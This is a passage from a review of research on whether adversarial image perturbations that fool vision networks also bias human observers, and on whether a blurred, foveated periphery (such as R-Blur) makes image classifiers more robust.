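The important comparison is between adversarial pictures and those with the perturbation flipped. About two thirds of the participants did worse on the adversarial version, whereas about half would have done so if the perturbation's orientation made no difference. The average difference was clear for pets and vegetables but borderline for the hazard group (p = 0.05), even though that group showed the strongest bias in the false condition. The hazard group had the fewest participants, so this mismatch may not mean much.

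Veerabadran and colleagues estimated that people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher on adversarial pictures than on flipped ones (95% confidence interval for the three groups together). The two unseen networks classified 85% to 95% of the flipped pictures correctly, but only 6% to 17% of the adversarial ones.

Yuan and colleagues put accuracy on clean pictures under these conditions at around 65%, only about 15 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing. A loss of 4 to 9 points is a large part of that margin, so people were a little less robust than the raw figures make them look. Even so, the perturbation weakened people's judgement without reversing it, whereas the networks nearly always got the picture wrong.

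The average also hides large differences between pictures. In a talk on the study, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human* (2018), Elsayed showed a picture from the pets group. Two of the 7 people who saw the clean version called it a cat. All 7 who saw the adversarial version did, but only 1 of 6 did when the perturbation was upside down. Few people saw each picture, and Elsayed presumably chose striking examples, so this mainly illustrates what a successful perturbation looked like.

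### Fast answers and slow answers

Response times fit the idea that the perturbations changed what people saw. In the false condition, people answered fastest for the hazard group, where the bias was strongest, and slowest for vegetables, where it was weakest. The correlation was perfect, but it is limited evidence because there were only three groups. According to the preprint, the same relationship held within groups, with people's choices reliably favouring the target when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

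Elsayed and colleagues interpret this as confidence. A perturbation that makes an aeroplane look slightly like a dog gives the person some evidence for an answer, so they respond sooner. When the picture shows a cat, the dog-like changes conflict with the cat's own features, so the person should hesitate. In all three groups, people did take longer on average to respond to adversarial pictures than to clean or flipped ones, but only two of those comparisons were statistically significant.

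Although the bias disappeared in slow answers, this does not establish that extra processing protects people, because the experimenters did not control how long people took to answer. The brain may have used the extra time to discard the perturbation, but people also hesitate when they have seen very little, and those trials would show little bias either way.

### What the experiment says about blur and eye movements

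The experiment is a weak test of peripheral blur, because the eye can resolve nearly all the detail in a 256-pixel picture of this size. An attack that ignored the blur might have worked nearly as well.

Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the retinal layer helped the attack change what people see. Their evidence was one picture of a cat that already looked rather like a dog, which they did not use in the experiment. The attack made the cat look like a dog when the layer was included, but less so when it was left out. They called this a preliminary exploration. Veerabadran and colleagues later wrote that the layer "was not essential" and that they could not detect a reliably strong increase in human bias from adding it.

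That later finding doesn't settle the matter for a steady gaze. It comes from a description of experiments in which people looked at images on their own screens at home for as long as they liked. The layer assumes one viewing distance and a gaze fixed on the middle, so it would have been a rather poor match for what those people saw. A proper test would show people pictures computed with and without the layer in the same 63 ms glimpse, preferably with enough pixels for peripheral blur to matter.

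The display ruled out eye movements, because the picture disappeared long before a first saccade would normally come. Even without a second fixation, and with perturbations designed to survive the blur, people kept most of their resistance, making only a few more errors than on the flipped pictures. Neither filtering by the eye nor looking around can therefore account for the resistance they showed in that glimpse. Part of the gap between people and networks does come from the attack itself, which suited the unseen networks better than it suited people because those networks were close relatives of the ten it targeted. The experiment also leaves open whether a lifetime of blurred input had already taught people to ignore such patterns.

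Elsayed and colleagues report that their pictures generally did not fool people who had no time limit. They suggest that lateral (sideways) and top-down (feedback) connections, which enable recurrent processing, matter for robustness. These connections may make people truly more robust when they have unlimited time. Alternatively, people may still be vulnerable, but to different perturbations, because attacks on networks without such connections don't transfer to a brain that is making full use of them.

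Both versions pass over eye movements, which Elsayed and colleagues had themselves listed as a difference between brains and networks. Unlimited viewing gives back new fixations and full recurrent processing together, so comparing it with a masked glimpse can't show which of them helps. The combinations look like this:

| Viewing conditions | New fixations | Recurrent processing | Test with adversarial pictures |
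|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, with a mask | No | Cut short | Elsayed and colleagues, 38 people |
| Brief, no mask, gaze held | No | Continues | Yuan and colleagues, two monkeys |
| Long, gaze held | No | Continues | None known |
| Long, free gaze | Yes | Continues | Elsayed and colleagues, an email survey about one picture |

### The evidence from longer viewing

In the experiment, 4 of the 6 people who briefly saw an adversarial picture of a spider called it a snake. None of the 13 people who answered the email survey about the same picture said it was a snake. In the talk, Elsayed concluded from the comparison that the effect "mostly vanishes" with long viewing.

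This may well be true of that spider, but one picture is very little to go on, especially one that stood out for fooling people in a glimpse. Even for this picture, zero out of 13 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. (When Veerabadran and colleagues later removed the time limit for cats and dogs, adversarial pictures still caused slightly more errors than the flipped ones.)

An effect can also seem to vanish for a statistical reason. Suppose that a person adds up noisy evidence for "spider" or "snake" and picks whichever is ahead, and that a perturbation lowers accuracy in a glimpse from 65% to 58.5%. If the noise follows a bell curve, the perturbation has shifted the evidence by 0.17 standard deviations. Now suppose the person has enough time to reach 98% on clean pictures. If the extra time brings in new evidence about the object, while the perturbation still causes the same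 shift, accuracy drops only to about 97%. The perturbation still affects the brain, but there is so much other evidence that it rarely changes the answer, and a survey of 13 people would almost certainly miss the difference.

If extra time instead only averages out the brain's own noise, the perturbation's effect grows at the same rate as the evidence for the object, and accuracy would fall from 98% to about 87%. A drop this large would be much easier to detect. If careful measurements did not show it, something about longer viewing must favour the object over the perturbation. New fixations or recurrent processing could do that.

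### The missing comparison

To separate these two explanations, an experimenter would need to show people adversarial pictures for, say, two seconds, and have half of them keep looking at the middle while the other half look around. An eye tracker could end any trial in which someone in the first group looks away from the middle.

If recurrent processing protects people from the perturbation, those who hold their gaze should resist it about as well as those who look around the picture. If combining several views protects them, those who look around should do better, and if peripheral blur protects them, those who look around should do worse, at least on a large, detailed picture.

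The false condition would suit such an experiment because neither answer is right and accuracy can't approach 100%. The experiment would still need clean pictures under both kinds of viewing, since it takes effort to hold one's gaze still, and this might make people worse at the task in general. Their eyes would still make tiny movements within a fixation, so the experiment could not test Fort and Lakshminarayanan's idea that this jitter protects people.

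Another group could keep their eyes still while the picture moves to reproduce the path of another participant's gaze. They would get much the same series of views without making any saccades. If they resisted as well as the explorers, eye movements would help only by providing different views.

No published study appears to have made this comparison with adversarial pictures. A reviewer of the 2018 paper asked how people would perform with longer or shorter time limits, but the final version reports only the spider survey.

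Yuan and colleagues came closest to isolating recurrent processing. Their perturbations from 14 networks resembled those of Elsayed and colleagues, but barely affected people or monkeys' neurons when viewed without a mask or a severe time limit. The monkeys' neurons resisted the perturbations without any new fixations, which is weak evidence against eye movements as the explanation. But the study had no masked condition, so it is unknown whether the perturbations would have worked even in a brief masked glimpse. The recordings also cover only some of the monkeys' neurons and don't show what the monkeys saw.

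The supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (Gaziv et al., 2023) adds tests with displays as short as 17 ms. People misclassified the altered animal images only modestly more often, if at all, in these shorter displays than at the original 200 ms. The tests used no mask and didn't compare fixed with free gaze, so they can't separate the effects of recurrent processing from those of eye movements either.

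## What people see with unlimited viewing time

People who can look at an adversarial picture for as long as they like still name it correctly almost every time, but their judgement is slightly biased in the direction the attacker intended. Veerabadran and colleagues found this bias by showing people two altered versions of one photograph side by side and asking which looked more like, for example, a cat, rather than asking them to name a picture.

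### Two versions of one photograph

Their Experiments 2 to 4 used this design, while Experiment 1 is the brief-glimpse study of 2018. Online participants in North America each made 96 choices, and both pictures stayed on the screen until they pressed a key. Eight extra trials had an obvious answer, and the researchers excluded people who failed these checks. The perturbations came from an attack on six networks at once, with ε at 2, 4, 8 or 16.

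In Experiment 2, participants might see two versions of a photograph of a cat. One perturbation made the networks more confident that it was a cat, and the other made them less confident. Participants then chose the more cat-like version, but they could have done this without seeing anything cat-like in the perturbation if one version looked sharper.

Experiment 3 used photographs of things other than cats. One version of each photograph had a perturbation towards "cat", and the control had the same perturbation flipped left to right. Both versions therefore had the same amount and texture of change, but one might still be more noticeable, and people might pick whichever looked odder. In a follow-up, people found the unflipped versions more distorted, but Veerabadran and colleagues showed that this did not explain the choices in Experiment 3.

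Experiment 4 dealt with that problem more directly. Participants might see two versions of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks they were asked to choose the more cat-like version, and in others the more truck-like one. Someone who always picked the odder version would be right for one question and wrong for the other, scoring 50%. But the question makes little sense, because neither omelette looks like a cat.

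| Experiment | The two versions | Participants | Choices that went the attacker's way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Towards and away from the true category | 389 | 53–55% |
| 3 | Towards a wrong category, and the same perturbation flipped | 396 | 55–57% |
| 4 | Towards two different wrong categories | 389 | 55–57% |

(The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average over all four sizes of perturbation. Guessing would give 50%.)

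The bias grew with ε in all three experiments and was already statistically reliable at ε = 2. In Experiment 4, people's responses matched the perturbation on 52% of trials at that size, so the three larger sizes must have averaged between 56% and 59%. The responses of a network that the attacker had no access to matched the perturbation 85.3% of the time at ε = 2.

In his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, showed the audience a pair of images at ε = 2. He estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the version perturbed towards "cat" than for the other. The effect was much larger than in the experiments, but the demonstration used only one pair, and people in an audience can see how others vote.

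### How small a two-point bias is

When people compare two versions of the same photograph, the content the versions share cancels out. Suppose a photograph of an omelette gives the brain 10 units of evidence for "omelette", and a perturbation adds 0.05 units for "cat". Someone naming the picture weighs 10 against 0.05 and answers "omelette" every time. If they instead have to pick the more cat-like version, they weigh 0.05 against 0, so even very weak evidence can decide the choice. A forced comparison can therefore detect very small effects on judgement, but it is a poor guide to how often a perturbation would make someone give the wrong name.

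Elsayed and Mozer report that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily, which is unsurprising. If each person's 96 choices were spread evenly over the four sizes, 24 of them were at ε = 2. Someone guessing would make the choice the attacker intended 12 times out of 24 on average, and a rate of 52% raises that to about 12.5, a difference nobody could notice in their own answers. Detecting it with any confidence would take about 2,500 choices from one person, and Veerabadran and colleagues could detect it only because they had more than 9,000 choices from the whole group.

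Inattention moves the rate towards 50%, but it explains little of the gap between people and the network. Even if people had clicked at random on half the trials, their rate on the other half would be only 54%.

A standard model of such choices gives a better idea of the gap. It assumes that each version produces a noisy impression of how cat-like it is, and that the person picks the version with the stronger impression. If the noise follows a bell curve, a rate of 52% means that the perturbations separate the two impressions by about 0.07 standard deviations. The network's 85.3% corresponds to about 1.5, which is 21 times as much. (This is a rough comparison, because a network has no noise of its own, and the model has to treat differences between pictures as noise instead.)

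Averaging over eye movements could not easily produce a gap that large, since even 15 unrelated fixations would weaken an attack by a factor of about 15 at most. Some of the gap must also come from the attack itself, which targeted networks rather than brains.

Across pictures, the bias in people was also only weakly correlated with the bias in a network that the attack had not targeted (correlations between 0.13 and 0.29).

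### Perturbations that follow edges

In their fifth experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues compared convolutional and self-attention networks to find out which produces the perturbations that people respond to most. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over a picture. A self-attention network cuts the picture into patches and lets every patch influence every other one. The researchers trained both types on the same data, and the networks were about equally accurate on ordinary photographs.

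In a repeat of Experiment 4 that tested each type of network separately, people chose as the attacker intended 51.5% of the time for the convolutional networks and 52.5% for the self-attention networks. The difference was not reliable. Experiment 5 then compared the two types directly at ε = 16. The 396 participants saw two versions of the same photograph, both perturbed towards the same category but each using a different type of network, and chose the version that looked more like that category. They picked the self-attention version between 60% and 63% of the time.

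The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, and these tended to line up with edges already in the photograph. People's preference for the version with more edges tended to grow with the difference in edges between the two versions, although the correlation was weak (0.16). This fits the view that people resist most perturbations because they rely on different features than networks do. Perturbations that alter an object's outline affect features closer to the ones people use, and they influence people more.

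*L-WISE* (2024) used the same principle to help people categorize pictures. Its perturbations strengthen a picture's true category, much like the "more cat-like" versions in Experiment 2, and they made people more likely to choose that category. One enhanced picture gained what looked like a second antelope in the foreground, so these perturbations can do much more than sharpen what is already there.

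### Naming a single picture

People also made relatively few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to name single adversarial pictures, even at ε = 16. Yuan and colleagues had found something similar with larger perturbations made for ordinary networks. Those results are compatible with a bias of a few points in a forced comparison, because naming a picture is a much less sensitive test.

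Large enough perturbations can still cause some naming errors. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog part of the brief-glimpse experiment, which used ε = 32, with 50 online participants and no time limit. People got 13.5% of the adversarial pictures wrong and 8.9% of the control pictures, which had the perturbation flipped. The researchers warn that some of this difference may come from the perturbation hiding useful detail, as in the brief glimpse. Because people had only two possible answers, we can't tell from an error whether the cat looked like a dog or was just hard to make out.

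The difference of 4.6 percentage points is similar to the 4 to 9 points in the brief glimpse, although people now made far fewer errors overall. This helps answer whether extra time favours the object over the perturbation, which the brief glimpse left open. In the glimpse, the perturbation shifted the evidence by about 0.17 standard deviations. If extra time strengthened the evidence for the object and left that shift unchanged, the perturbation should raise the error rate from 8.9% to about 12%. If extra time strengthened both equally, the perturbation should raise it to about 23%. The actual rate was 13.5%, which is much closer to the first prediction.

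So extra time seems to favour the object, though it does not remove the perturbation's effect. The estimate is rough because the two experiments tested different people on different screens. Careless clicks could account for some of the 8.9%, and allowing for them would bring the result closer to the second prediction. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of new fixations from that of recurrent processing.

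### What nobody knows about the viewers' eyes

The online experiments give little information about peripheral blur, because people used their own computers and nobody recorded where they looked, how large the pictures were or how far away they sat. The attack included a layer that imitated the eye's blur, but the layer made no clear difference to the bias, roughly as expected for pictures only 256 pixels wide.

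The screen showed two pictures at once, and on many desktop monitors each would span about 6° from 60 cm away. If a person looked at a point about 7° from the middle of the second picture, they could resolve detail of only 5 to 9 cycles per degree in it at ε = 2, although the picture contained detail of up to about 21. They would have had to look at each picture in turn to compare the finer parts of the perturbations. Most people presumably did, but an eye tracker would be needed to confirm it.

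Because the viewing conditions were unknown, Veerabadran and colleagues made perturbations that would work under many conditions. At each step of the attack, the program rotated the picture by a random angle of up to 30°, shrank it to as little as half its size and shifted it by up to a quarter of its width. Athalye and colleagues had used the same method to fool networks from many views.

Eye movements also shift the picture across the retina, so these perturbations should survive them better than most. They still swayed people only slightly, which again suggests that eye movements are not the main protection. This evidence is weak, because a perturbation that works on shifted pictures in a network may not do so in a brain. The experiments do show that free gaze and unlimited time together don't completely remove the bias.

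### Guessing the machine's label

Researchers also disagree about whether people can work out how a network labels an adversarial image. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had given surprising answers to some images and asked them to guess those answers. Many of the images were fooling images, meaningless-looking patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. Others were altered digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with adversarial textures.

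People did better than chance on every set of images. When they chose between the network's label for a pattern and a random one, they picked the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants picked it more than half the time. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition predicts a machine's mistakes better than researchers had assumed.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that counting the participants who beat chance makes the agreement look stronger than it is. In one experiment, people chose from 48 labels for each of 48 images, so guessing would match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, plus half of those with exactly one. By this method, about 90% of people agreed with it, but so would 45% of people wearing blindfolds.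 None of the 335 people who did this task in its two versions matched the network on even half the images. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of images on which people matched the network:

| Images and choice | Average match | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns: network's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns: network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
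| Patterns: one of 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Images like television static: one of eight | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: one of the nine other digits | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise: two labels | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with adversarial textures: two labels | 60% | 50% |

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. In the most telling one, people chose one of four labels for each of ten of the original patterns. When the other three labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the other three shared some visible feature with the pattern, they chose it 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, a network had labelled a glowing orange curve as a volcano, and the other options were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People can evidently use the curve to rule out labels that don't fit it,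 but not to choose "volcano" over other labels that do.

Agreement also depended on the choice of images. Replacing one pattern with another that the network gave the same label with equal confidence could push agreement below chance. People also did no better than guessing on new static-like images that Dujmović and colleagues made by gradient descent. When the alternatives were well matched, people chose the networks' label less often than chance, even for patterns that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way.

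Chaz Firestone, who reviewed Dujmović and colleagues' paper, replied in the published reviews that his claim had been more modest. An earlier paper had called such images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and he and Zhou had set out to refute that. He compared their test to testing a diet that someone has called totally ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the claim is wrong, even if nobody loses much.

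Both sides are right, because they asked different questions. Some of these images contain hints that people can use, but the hints are usually too weak to identify the object. An appendix to *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports results for each of the 48 patterns. People's answers clearly favoured the network's label for only eight of them, and a majority chose it for only one, a pattern labelled "chain-link fence" that does look like one.

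Most of this has little to do with resistance to small perturbations, because a fooling image has no original object for people to keep recognising. It does suggest a weakness in Veerabadran and colleagues' Experiment 4, however. The four pairs of categories were sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock, so each pair set an animal against an artefact. A faint hint of fur or of straight edges might be enough to produce the bias, without anything specific to cats. Pairs such as cat and dog would be a stricter test at these small sizes. (The brief-glimpse experiment did use cats and dogs, but with much larger perturbations.)

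The two sides also disagree about acuity. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the adversarial panda, even in a forced choice, and thought that the limits of the eye might be the reason. People would then miss such a perturbation even if they recognised objects the same way networks do. Dujmović and colleagues replied that acuity cannot be the main explanation, because networks also fail on objects with altered colours or at unusual angles, and people can easily see those changes.

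That reply shows that networks have other weaknesses that acuity can't explain, but not whether acuity explains people's resistance to faint perturbations. The bias at ε = 2 is better evidence on that question because it shows that the eye doesn't filter out such perturbations completely.

Zhou and Firestone also distinguish between resembling something and being it, which helps to explain the difference between bias and misclassification. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. People can make this distinction, while a classifier can only pick the best label on its list. The question "Which looks more like a cat?" is about resemblance, so people can answer it in the attacker's favour without mistaking what the picture shows.

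### Newer experiments

No other group appears to have directly repeated Veerabadran and colleagues' paired comparisons, so the evidence for the bias at ε = 2 comes from one team. That team's evidence is fairly strong, since the bias appeared in three experiments with different controls and more than a thousand participants.

Reznik and colleagues also gave people unlimited time in 2026, but their pictures were computer-generated, with no original and no limit on ε. Participants rated how sure they were of each answer. When they were certain, their answers matched the majority choice of other people about 93% of the time, but matched each of the four adversarially trained networks that the pictures targeted only 48% to 53% of the time. So guessing at unclear pictures does not fully explain the mismatch between people and networks. This agrees with what Dujmović and colleagues found for ordinary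 networks, though neither study measured how people respond to a slightly altered photograph.

People can also do worse than a network on altered pictures. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, made large, obvious changes to CIFAR-10 pictures while keeping a chosen network's answer correct. The network still got every picture right when the objects had turned into coloured noise. A second network got only 48.5% right, and five people in a pilot study also did much worse than the first network. This is little evidence of a specifically human weakness, because the changes were tailored to the first network and fooled the second one too.

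### Which kind of immunity is left

Adversarial perturbations can affect human judgement even when people have unlimited viewing time. The effect occurs at ε = 2, a size at which most people would say the two pictures look the same.

At ε = 2, participants felt that they were guessing, which suggests that they were unaware of whatever swayed them. At ε = 16, the perturbations are easier to see, but people still name the picture correctly.

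People generally still name pictures correctly when the perturbations are made with ordinary networks and are no larger than ε = 16. They do less well at ε = 32, where people with unlimited time made about five more errors per hundred pictures than on the controls. Gaziv and colleagues made people misname animals while leaving most of each photograph intact, using fairly large changes computed on adversarially trained networks.

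## Whether a blurred periphery makes neural networks robust

Researchers can't remove a person's blurred periphery, but they can train one network with a periphery and another without it, then attack both. Networks with a periphery tend to resist very small perturbations better. In the best-known case, however, much of the gain comes from random noise that the researchers added along with the blur, and the gain almost disappears at ε = 2 when the network has to tell 1,000 categories apart.

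### Three kinds of artificial periphery

The most direct method leaves every pixel in place and blurs the picture more strongly further from a chosen fixation point. Shah and Raj call their version R-Blur, short for Retina Blur. Another method samples the picture more densely near fixation, so that area fills more of the pixel grid and the outer parts shrink. The third method imitates crowding by replacing each patch of the periphery with a jumbled version that has a similar texture.

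Most of these models also average their answers over five fixation points, so the effect of the periphery has to be separated from the effect of averaging. *SAFER-AiD* (2025) adds a second model that reconstructs a complete image from a series of foveated views and passes it to an ordinary classifier.

### How R-Blur processes a picture

R-Blur first adds random noise to every pixel value to imitate the irregular firing of the eye's light-sensitive cells. During training, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.125 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. That is many times larger than the perturbations in the tests.

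R-Blur then makes a colour copy of the picture, which stands for what the cones see, and a grey copy, which stands for what the rods see. It works out the eccentricity e of each pixel as

e = the larger of |x − x₀| and |y − y₀|, divided by W

where (x₀, y₀) is the fixation point and W is the width of the visual field, taken here as 224 pixels. Pixels with the same eccentricity form squares around the fixation point instead of circles, which makes the computation faster.

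Each pixel gets two acuity values. Colour acuity is highest at fixation and drops steeply, with a long shallow tail. Grey acuity is close to zero at fixation and rises further out, but never above 0.12. These values set the strength of the blur. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and its width σ (a standard deviation, in pixels) is

σ = 0.05 × W × (1 − acuity)

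An acuity of 1 gives no blur, and an acuity of 0 gives a blur of 11.2 pixels. The colour copy is therefore sharp near fixation and very blurry far from it. The grey copy has a blur of at least 9.9 pixels everywhere.

Finally, R-Blur mixes the two copies in proportion to their acuities:

final pixel = (colour × colour acuity + grey × grey acuity) / (colour acuity + grey acuity)

At fixation, nearly everything comes from the colour copy. Where both acuities are 0.1, both copies are blurred by about 10 pixels and the result is half grey. In the tests, the part of the picture in focus was 48 pixels wide and covered about 5% of the area.

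R-Blur's periphery is much blurrier than a person's. At its strongest blur, 10.9 pixels, a pattern with nine cycles across the picture keeps only about 2% of its contrast. By the older acuity constants, someone sitting just close enough to see the picture's finest detail at its centre could still resolve a pattern with about 79 cycles across the picture at its side edges. Shah and Raj found that a fifth of their chosen blur strength worked about as well, but even that removes detail people would see. Results with R-Blur can therefore show that some kind of periphery helps a network, but not that a human-like one does.

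### R-Blur under attack

Shah and Raj put R-Blur in front of an 18-layer network during both training and testing, and compared it with several alternatives. One was VOneBlock, which has no blurred periphery. It replaces a network's first layers with fixed filters that simulate cells in the primary visual cortex, and adds random noise. Another averaged a network's outputs over five rotated, shifted and slanted versions of the picture. A third was a network adversarially trained at ε of about 2.

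| Network (ImageNet) | Clean pictures | White-box attack | Ordinary damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 70.3% | 0.1% | 33.6% |
| Five shifted and rotated versions | 68.3% | 2.0% | 30.8% |
| Resampled periphery | 67.7% | 2.2% | 32.5% |
| Simulated early visual cortex (VOneBlock) | 68.7% | 11.9% | 35.8% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 17.2% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 43.5% | 34.2% |

(The attack scores average over several sizes of perturbation. Ordinary damage means 17 kinds of corruption, such as snow, fog and motion blur, at five levels of severity.)

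R-Blur and adversarial training both lower accuracy on clean pictures by about ten points, but adversarial training gives two and a half times R-Blur's accuracy under attack. R-Blur, however, also helps with ordinary image damage, which adversarial training hardly does. Shah and Raj reasonably take this as a sign that R-Blur's resistance is more general, and that resistance is also closer to human behavior.

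The ranking of the three biologically inspired networks corresponds more closely to their use of noise than to their use of a periphery. The resampled network, which has a periphery but no added noise, scores 2.2%, while VOneBlock, which has noise but no periphery, scores 11.9%.

The averages also don't show how quickly R-Blur's accuracy falls as the perturbations get larger. The table below gives its accuracy at each perturbation size on four image datasets. Ecoset contains photographs of 565 kinds of everyday object, and Ecoset-10 is a subset with ten kinds.

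| Size of perturbation | CIFAR-10 | Ecoset-10 | Ecoset | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε ≈ 0.5 | 84% | 81% | 44% | 35% |
| ε ≈ 1 | 77% | 70% | 26% | 18% |
| ε ≈ 2 | 57% | 44% | 6% | 2% |

An ε of 0.5 is half the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. At ε ≈ 2, R-Blur still classifies images fairly well with ten categories but gets almost everything wrong with 1,000, probably because the attacker then has many more nearby wrong answers to choose from. In the forced comparisons by Veerabadran and colleagues, a perturbation of this size moved people's choices only two percentage points away from guessing. Comparing R-Blur with people in this way favours people, since the attacker had R-Blur's gradients and not theirs, but the gap is very large.

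These scores seem to measure real resistance rather than gradient masking. Running the attack for more than 25 steps barely lowered R-Blur's accuracy, and a standard set of four attacks lowered it by at most three points. Shah and Raj also computed the attack as though R-Blur were not there. ImageNet accuracy was 52% under that attack and about 19% under one that used the true gradients, so the gradients that pass through R-Blur are useful to an attacker. However, Shah and Raj did not test whether an attack could misdirect the model's fixations, because they chose the fixation points on the clean picture and kept them fixed.

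### How much of the gain comes from the periphery

To find out which parts of R-Blur mattered, Shah and Raj removed them one at a time and also tested simpler networks. They ran these tests on Ecoset-10 at ε ≈ 2, where the plain network scores 0%.

| Version | Clean pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Complete R-Blur | 89% | 44% |
| Without the loss of colour | 89% | 43% |
| With one central fixation instead of five | 88% | 34% |
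| Without blur | 87% | 17% |
| Without noise | 90% | 11% |
| Only noise and uniform blur | 85% | 36% |
| Only noise | 91% | 30% |
| Only uniform blur | 88% | 5% |

Removing the noise caused the largest drop, 33 points. Removing the variable blur lowered the score by 27 points, and using a single fixation lowered it by ten. The loss of colour made almost no difference. A strong uniform blur alone reached only 5%, so Shah and Raj conclude that blur itself explains only a fraction of the effect and that how it varies across the picture is important.

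The same results also support a less favourable conclusion. With one central fixation, R-Blur scores 34%. A network with noise and a uniform blur, which has no periphery at all, scores 36%. So for a single look, a blur that grows with eccentricity did no better than the same blur everywhere, as long as the network also had noise. The complete model's lead of eight points appears only when it combines several fixations. (The parts also interact in ways that are hard to explain. Noise alone scores 30%, but R-Blur without its blur scores only 17%, even though it still has the noise.)

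R-Blur helps somewhat more on ImageNet. At ε ≈ 0.5, it scores 35%, and a network trained only with noise scores 34%. At ε ≈ 1, R-Blur drops to 18% and the noise-only network to 10%. Uniform blur alone scores 7% and 1%. The blur and the fixations together therefore add something when the task is hard, but not enough to withstand a perturbation twice as large.

Noise and variable blur may work well together because they act on different parts of the picture. R-Blur adds the noise before blurring, and a blur of 10 pixels averages over so many neighbours that the noise's standard deviation falls from 32 to less than 1. The periphery ends up blurry and almost free of noise. The area around fixation stays sharp but keeps all of the noise, which makes faint fine detail there unreliable too. This would also fit Shah and Raj's observation that stronger noise did little harm to accuracy on clean pictures.

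### The certification test

The results of every test so far depend on how good the attack is. Certification avoids this problem by proving that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. Shah and Raj used a method that Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published in 2019. It classifies 100,000 copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and takes the most common answer.

Suppose that the network answers "panda" for a share p of the noisy copies. A small perturbation moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the old and new clouds still overlap almost completely, so the share of "panda" answers cannot change by much. "Panda" is certain to remain the most common answer if the total size of the perturbation, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, is less than

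R = s × z(p)

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, and z(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. If p is 84%, z is about 1, so noise with s = 0.125 gives a certified radius of about 0.125. The method can only estimate p from a sample, so its guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

Shah and Raj measured certified accuracy on 200 pictures each from ImageNet and Ecoset. A network trained only with noise did slightly better than R-Blur when the test used the same amount of noise as training, but when the test used twice as much, R-Blur was more than ten percentage points ahead at a radius of 1 on ImageNet. A version of R-Blur trained without any noise still reached more than half the certified accuracy of the version trained with it, which is the best evidence that the blur itself adds some robustness.

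The guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to a single answer from the network. It also covers only tiny changes. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 1 allows a typical change of two thirds of a brightness level.

### Resampling the picture

The resampling method in Shah and Raj's comparison came from *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Reddy, Pant and colleagues, 2020), which reported much more favourable results. Its experiments mainly used ImageNet10, a set of ten visually distinct categories such as pandas, snakes and sharks, with pictures 320 pixels wide. The "retinal" model resampled each picture to imitate the falling density of cones. The "cortical" model imitated the range of scales at which the visual cortex works. It cut out squares 40, 80, 160 and 240 pixels wide around the fixation point, shrank them all to 40 pixels,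 and passed each to its own branch of the network. Both models averaged their outputs over five preset fixation points.

Most of the attacks used projected gradient descent with five steps of ε/3. Reddy and colleagues compared each model with the better of two baselines, a plain network and one that averaged its answers over five ordinary crops. For ε up to 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1 (about 5 on a scale of 0 to 255), the models were 0 to 30 percentage points more accurate under attack than the better baseline, depending on the attack and the pictures. For larger ε, they had little or no advantage.

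In one test, the retinal model scored 84% at ε ≈ 1.3, 60% at 2.6, 24% at 5 and 1% at 13. The test was also lenient, because it used only ten categories and counted an attack as successful only if the right answer dropped out of the model's top three. Under Shah and Raj's stronger attack on all of ImageNet, a resampled network scored about 8% at ε ≈ 0.5 and 0% at ε ≈ 1. The difference probably has more to do with the number of categories than with the number of attack steps, since Reddy and colleagues found similar gains with a 20-step attack.

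Resampling has the advantage of not reducing accuracy on clean pictures. The retinal model classified 62.9% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 61.3% for the better baseline and 56.3% for the cortical model.

Reddy and colleagues concluded that the gain came mainly from the uneven sampling, because cropping the picture and enlarging the crop evenly made a network less robust than the better baseline. They speculate that uneven sampling teaches the network to use larger features. A model with both mechanisms was no more robust than a model with one.

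They suggest that the two mechanisms partly explain why people resist small perturbations, while something like an anomaly detector handles larger ones. One problem is that the models' advantage fades above ε ≈ 5, but people with unlimited time still name pictures correctly at ε = 16. The anomaly detector would have to account for that difference, and none of these experiments tests for one.

### Texture instead of blur

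Human peripheral vision jumbles detail more than it blurs it, so a texture-like periphery is arguably more realistic than a blurred one. Deza and Konkle (2020) built one using two networks in *Emergent Properties of Foveated Perceptual Systems*. The first network turns a picture into internal features. For each patch of the periphery, they then push these features towards a texture with the same statistics, using larger patches further from fixation. The second network turns the features back into a picture, which looks scrambled rather than blurred away from fixation.

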